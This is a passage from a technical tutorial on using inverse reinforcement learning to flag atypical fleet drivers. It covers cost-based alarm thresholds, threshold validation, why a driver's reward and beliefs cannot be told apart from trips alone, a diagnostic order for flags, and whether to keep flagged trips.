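If missing an atypical driver is as bad as a false alarm, the best cutoff is three main-road trips. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the best cutoff is four, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, five. A cutoff of six or seven rarely makes sense, because it adds hundreds of false alarms and finds almost no more atypical drivers. Real anomalies overlap with normal driving much more than the ones here do, so the best cutoff usually depends more on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

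The same reasoning applies to published detectors. At 1% prevalence, acting on TRAP's flags is better than doing nothing only if a miss is at least 25 times as bad as a false alarm. Compared with Isolation Forest, TRAP would miss 36 fewer anomalies in 10,000 trips but raise about 2,050 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss is worse than about 57 false alarms. That may well be true of a missed crash but probably not of a missed detour. TRAP could also use a stricter threshold than the benchmark's, but we can't tell from its AUC of 0.90 how much recall would remain.

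Operators seldom have the model of anomalous driving needed to compute a likelihood ratio. They can instead estimate p by reviewing a random sample of drivers in each score band, including bands that would not raise an alarm. If eight of 100 reviewed drivers in a band are anomalous, flagging that band is worthwhile when a miss is more than 11.5 times as harmful as a false alarm.

### Validating the threshold on separate drivers

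The operator needs three separate sets of drivers: one to fit the reward, one to set the threshold and one to measure the error rates. As in the comparison of groups, all of a driver's trips belong in the same set. Choosing and testing the threshold on the same set makes the error rates look too low, because the cutoff that works best on that set does so partly by chance.

Scores from normal drivers in the second set can be used to set the false-alarm rate without assuming a particular score distribution. If a new normal driver is comparable to 999 normal drivers in that set, the new driver's score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks. Flagging new drivers who score below the tenth-lowest of the 999 gives an expected false-alarm rate of at most 1%. The drivers must have similar numbers of trips, or the score must correct for the difference.

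Anomalous drivers in this set can make the threshold far too lenient. If 10% of the drivers in the two-road example are atypical, 2.8% of the whole set never take the main road. A rule that can flag at most 1% of the set could then flag nobody. The operator should review the lowest scorers and remove those confirmed as anomalous. Removing every low scorer would also remove normal drivers with low scores, and the threshold would then flag too many new drivers.

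The third set has to be large enough to measure a small error rate. If none of 300 normal drivers raises an alarm, the true false-alarm rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Measuring recall requires known anomalies, and detecting 8 of 10 is compatible with a true recall from 44% to 97%. The operator can report recall separately for each kind of anomaly. The precision formula, applied with several plausible prevalences, can then be used to estimate how many flags reviewers will handle and how many will be correct.

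## Finding out why a driver was flagged

A flagged driver may have a different goal, make mistakes or have information that other drivers lack. The model may also be at fault, either because its reward leaves out a feature that matters to the driver or because the analyst assumed the wrong link between reward and behaviour. Driving records alone are often not enough to distinguish these causes, although each calls for a different response.

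### Several explanations for the same trips

Suppose the main road in the two-road example closes for repairs, and one driver hears about it before the rest of the fleet. The others still set out along the main road and turn back at the barrier, while this driver takes that road on only one of 10 trips. The analyst's map does not show the closure, so the driver who knew about it is flagged.

Let q be the probability that a driver assigns to a closure and c the cost of running into one. The Boltzmann model then gives

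P(main road) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (w − q c)))

No matter how many trips the driver makes, they determine only the combined value β(w − qc). Under each of the following explanations, this value is −2, which corresponds to taking the main road on 12% of trips.

| Explanation | Values |
|---|---|
| Prefers the side road | β = 1, w = −2, q = 0 |
| Knows that the main road is closed | β = 1, w = 2, q = 1, c = 4 |
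| Wrongly believes that it is closed | β = 1, w = 2, q = 1, c = 4 |
| Consistently picks the worse road by mistake | β = −1, w = 2, q = 0 |
| Drives a van too tall for a bridge on the main road, which the features omit | β = 1, w = 2 − 4, q = 0 |

According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general result in 2018: a single dataset cannot reveal both the reward and the behaviour model, even if the analyst favours the simplest combination of the two.

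Even a perfect fit does not show why the driver avoided the main road. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an analyst can reproduce any behaviour exactly by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability. For this driver, that gives −2.13 for the main road and −0.13 for the side road. These rewards fit the trips during the closure, but they also predict that the driver will keep avoiding the main road after it reopens. More generally, Tran and colleagues explain that when the model omits part of the driver's situation, the learned reward can include the effects of the driver's beliefs and constraints.

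### A careful driver among speeders

Suppose 90 drivers in the same fleet exceed the speed limit on 88% of trips, while the other 10 do so on only 12%. The numbers are the same as in the two-road example, with speeding in place of taking the main road. A joint fit therefore learns a preference for speeding and flags the careful drivers.

If the 90 were the careful drivers instead, the calculation would be the same with the labels swapped, so it cannot show which group drives safely. The shared reward describes how most of the drivers behave, and an operator needs other evidence, such as speed limits and crash records, to judge whether that behavior is safe or right.

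Splitting a driver's lost value by feature can help a reviewer spot such cases. Suppose the learned weights are −0.5 per minute and −1 per mile. A careful driver who takes four minutes longer over the usual route loses 2 units, all from time. A driver whose detour adds two minutes and one mile also loses 2 units, but half of that comes from distance. The two drivers have the same score, but only the second took a longer route. The split is less reliable when time and distance nearly always rise together, because shifting weight from one to the other then has little effect on the likelihood.

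### When a wrong behaviour model does no harm

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out how far real behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes unsound. They use two standards. The weaker requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order. The table includes the maximum causal entropy model, the version of the maximum-entropy model for actions with uncertain outcomes.

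| Assumed model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Only if the model is exactly right | No guarantee, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann | If the best actions are the most likely ones in every state | Only if nothing but β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | Under a condition with no simple description | Only if nothing but the entropy weight is wrong |

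The weaker condition for the Boltzmann model is fairly easy to meet. Formally, it also requires drivers to take every action sometimes, but Skalse and Abate expect that most algorithms can work without this requirement. If an inattentive driver with w = 2 takes the main road on 60% of trips, the estimate of w is 0.41, which is too low but still correctly favours the main road. A driver who usually takes a familiar but worse road violates the condition, and the estimate then favours that road.

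Drivers who follow the maximum-entropy model can also depart from the Boltzmann model. In the earlier example of three routes, two of which share their first stretch, suppose the separate route is better than each of the others by 0.1. About 64% of drivers still choose the shared stretch, because two routes continue from it. An analyst who assumes the Boltzmann model would wrongly conclude that the shared stretch is better by 0.59.

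None of the three models is robust to wrong transition probabilities, and none is robust to a wrong discount factor if actions affect what happens next. The closed road is an example of wrong transition probabilities because the analyst's map shows a through road where there is a barrier.

Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies the same way. If the discount factor or the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, nobody can guarantee an error below 0.5, and two rewards that far apart have almost nothing in common.

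Potential shaping shows how a small error in the discount factor can have such a large effect. Suppose the analyst assumes γ = 0.99 but the driver's true value is 0.98. Adding the shaping term 0.99 Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward doesn't change how well it fits under the analyst's model. Under the driver's discount factor, however, the term that leaves optimal behavior unchanged is 0.98 Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so the extra 0.01 Φ(s′) is a real change in the reward. If Φ is 1,000 in one district, the learned reward could contain a spurious bonus of 10 for every step that ends there.

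Small errors in the observed behaviour can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. In the two-road example, a driver with w = 0.1 takes the main road on 52.5% of trips, and one with w = −0.1 takes it on 47.5%. These drivers have opposite preferences, but their shares differ by only 5 percentage points, and with 10 trips the standard error of each observed share is about 16 percentage points.

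All of these results are worst-case and allow almost any reward function. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the reward, for example to a few features, may rule out the worst cases, provided that the true reward meets the restriction. Their positive results are also limited because their analysis assumes unlimited data, as Skalse and Abate (2023) explain in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of the 2022 work. For a flagged driver, the sign of a strong preference is therefore more trustworthy than its exact size, as long as the map is right and the driver usually picks the better option.

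### How much the records leave open

Several recent methods keep the feasible set, which contains every reward consistent with the evidence, instead of choosing one reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use this set to find the worst error an analyst could make. To estimate how much a person prefers one policy to another, their algorithm finds the smallest and largest preference implied by any reward in the set and returns the midpoint. The worst-case error is then half the difference between the two.

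They illustrate this with a simulated three-lane road on which a person, Alice, values some objects more than others. Her true preference for always steering right over always steering left is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons, are consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.2, could be wrong by up to 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could be wrong by up to 1.64. The range extends well below and above zero, so the feedback does not determine which policy Alice prefers.

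The guarantee assumes that the true reward satisfies all the feedback and that at least one reward satisfies it by a margin. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The method could keep a reviewer from inferring a preference that a driver's trips do not establish. It would not show whether the driver acted on a preference or a belief, because the analyst must state in advance how close to optimal each demonstration is.

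Kim and colleagues rely on similar statements about how suboptimal each demonstrator is. If the declared levels of suboptimality are high enough to keep the true reward in the feasible set, each new demonstrator either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator has a low enough declared level and spends enough time on actions that nobody has yet demonstrated.

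One experiment by Kim and colleagues resembles the closed-road case. On a grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one and otherwise took the best route without shortcuts. The experiment measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal when scored by the learned reward. With their method, this error fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a maximum-entropy fit to the pooled trips, it barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550. Drivers with different partial knowledge can therefore together reveal a goal they share, even if none of them drives optimally.

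The method still does not explain an individual flag, because the declared loss covers both ignorance and carelessness. For the driver who takes the main road on 12% of trips, a declared loss of 0.12 per trip rules out the fleet's reward, as before, and suggests a preference for the side road. If the analyst allows a loss of 0.88 per trip, every reward difference from −1 to 1 remains possible, including the fleet's. Whether the flag is attributed to a different goal or to a mistake therefore depends on how competent the analyst assumes the driver to be.

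An analyst also cannot test for a common goal by checking whether the feasible set is empty. The set always contains a constant reward, because every driver is optimal under it. Kim and colleagues suggest excluding such rewards with extra constraints, such as a minimum performance gap between better and worse demonstrators.

### Separating preferences from beliefs

Rawat and Rust's survey compares IRL with dynamic discrete choice, the branch of economics that estimates people's preferences from sequences of decisions. It shows how much is missing when an analyst observes only behaviour. By their count, a problem with 10 states and three actions has 321 unknowns in the reward, the beliefs and the discount factor, but the choice probabilities supply only 20 numbers. Rawat and Rust describe several assumptions that can close the gap:

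- If the reward is known, choices can reveal beliefs. Economists have estimated what professional tennis players believe about their serves by assuming that a player wants to win the game and by restricting the form of the beliefs.
- If beliefs match the true probabilities, an assumption called rational expectations, the analyst can estimate them from data. With a known discount factor and one action of known reward in every state, the choices then determine the other rewards.
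- If the same person acts in sufficiently different environments, the changes in behaviour can resolve the ambiguity, as Cao and colleagues showed.

Under the first approach, if w = 2 and c = 4, a combined value of −2 means that q = 1, so the flagged driver must be certain of a closure. But this assumes that the driver shares the fleet's reward, which is the point in dispute. The rational expectations assumption would fail if the driver's belief about the closure were wrong, or if the analyst estimated the probabilities from days when the road was open. Route choice also has no obvious action whose reward is known, unlike tennis, where a player either wins or loses.

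For a fleet, the most practical source of evidence is driving in different environments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test for whether two environments differ enough. The reward is identifiable up to a constant only if a matrix built from their transition probabilities and discount factors has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. A version of the test for rewards with a few chosen features is easier to satisfy. Both versions assume that the reward stays the same across environments and that drivers follow the entropy-regularised model with correct beliefs.

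They also prove that no number of drivers is enough to identify the full reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the driver's actions. One reason is that a dislike of rain itself affects every available action equally, so it doesn't change which one the driver chooses. A reviewer seldom needs to know about that dislike, but may need to know whether rain makes a driver avoid the main road. Comparing wet and dry days can help answer that.

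Goals and knowledge can also change over time. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning to act well. In one of their models, the learner's average loss compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, and in the other, behaviour converges to an optimal Boltzmann policy. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Either model suits a new driver better than a constant β, but the analyst has to assume that the driver is learning.

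Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that change partway through a trajectory, as when a taxi picks up a passenger. Given the transition probabilities and the policy at every time step, their algorithm finds in polynomial time an explanation with the fewest reward changes. A single flagged trip does not reveal a whole policy, so an operator would need many similar trips. A driver who changes route after hearing about a road closure on the radio could also appear to have changed goals, because the algorithm takes the driver's knowledge of the roads as given.

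### A diagnostic order

The first three steps below use records the operator already has. The fourth may require waiting for new trips, and the last takes up the driver's time and may damage trust, so it makes sense to rule out simpler causes first.

1. Inspect the data. Check the raw GPS trace, the map matching and the driver's identity. If the side-road trips disappear after better map matching, or all come from one faulty device, the diagnosis changes to a recording error. If two people share an account, separate their trips and score them again.

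2. Add the suspected feature and refit. Suppose that eight of the flagged driver's nine side-road trips took place while the main road was closed. That leaves one trip on each road, and a typical driver takes the side road at least once in two trips 22% of the time, so nothing unusual remains. If most of the side-road trips took place when the road was open, the closure does not explain the flag. The closure dates should come from the road authority and not from the driver's own trips.

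3. Vary the behaviour model. Refit with the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, several plausible discount factors and the routes that the driver could actually use. If the flag disappears under a reasonable alternative that predicts other drivers equally well, it is weak evidence of unusual conduct. A flag that survives every version makes a modelling error less likely, but the driver could still have a different goal, make mistakes or know something the analyst doesn't.

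4. Compare the same driver across situations. Once the main road has reopened and the driver knows it, a return to the main road on nine of 10 trips would be about 8.9 million times as likely under the fleet's preference as under the opposite one. That would point strongly to information as the cause. Continued avoidance would suggest a different goal, a habit or another missing feature. If the driver's choices gradually approach the fleet's over several weeks without any change in the roads, inexperience becomes more likely.

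5. Ask the driver, and have a reviewer check the answer. If dispatch records or video confirm a closure or a passenger's request, the driver had a good reason that the model missed. If they contradict the driver's account, a mistake or a deliberate detour becomes more likely. A driver who inflates fares has a motive to invent a traffic jam, so an unsupported answer settles little. When none of the steps supports a particular cause, the reviewer should record the flag as unexplained.

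At the last step, the reviewer should also compare the careful driver's conduct with the law and the operator's own rules. Even if the reviewer establishes that the driver prefers to keep to the speed limit, having a different goal from other drivers is no reason for a warning.

### Removing or keeping flagged trips

The main argument for removing outliers from the training data is that they bias the shared reward, which makes every later score less informative. There is little argument for keeping recording errors, because those trips never happened as recorded.

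Removing a flagged driver's data is riskier when the unusual driving really happened. If the analyst deletes every trip that avoids a closed road, a route planner trained on the rest has no examples of detours and may send every driver to the closure. In Kim and colleagues' grid experiment, each demonstrator contributed a shortcut that the others did not know, so removing any one of them would have removed a shortcut from the data. In the speeding fleet, deleting the 10 careful drivers would remove most of the examples of lawful driving from the data used to train an automated car.

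Repeated deletion can also distort the reward learned from a fleet without any atypical drivers, because each round makes ordinary variation look more abnormal. Suppose an analyst fits the reward to the 90 typical drivers, deletes those with seven or fewer main-road trips out of 10, and refits. The expected estimate of w rises from 2.00 to 2.26. Deleting the drivers with eight main-road trips raises it to 2.80. If the analyst then deletes those with nine, only drivers who never took the side road remain, and the estimate becomes infinite.

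A safer policy is to keep the original records and decide how to use each trip after the diagnosis. If a missing feature explains the flag, the analyst can add the feature and restore the trip at full weight. The analyst can leave trips with a different but legitimate goal out of the shared reward and, if there are enough of them to form a group, learn a separate reward from them. Careless trips can keep a low weight. An operator who wants to teach safe driving may give the careful minority more weight than the majority, but should then not call the result the fleet's shared reward.
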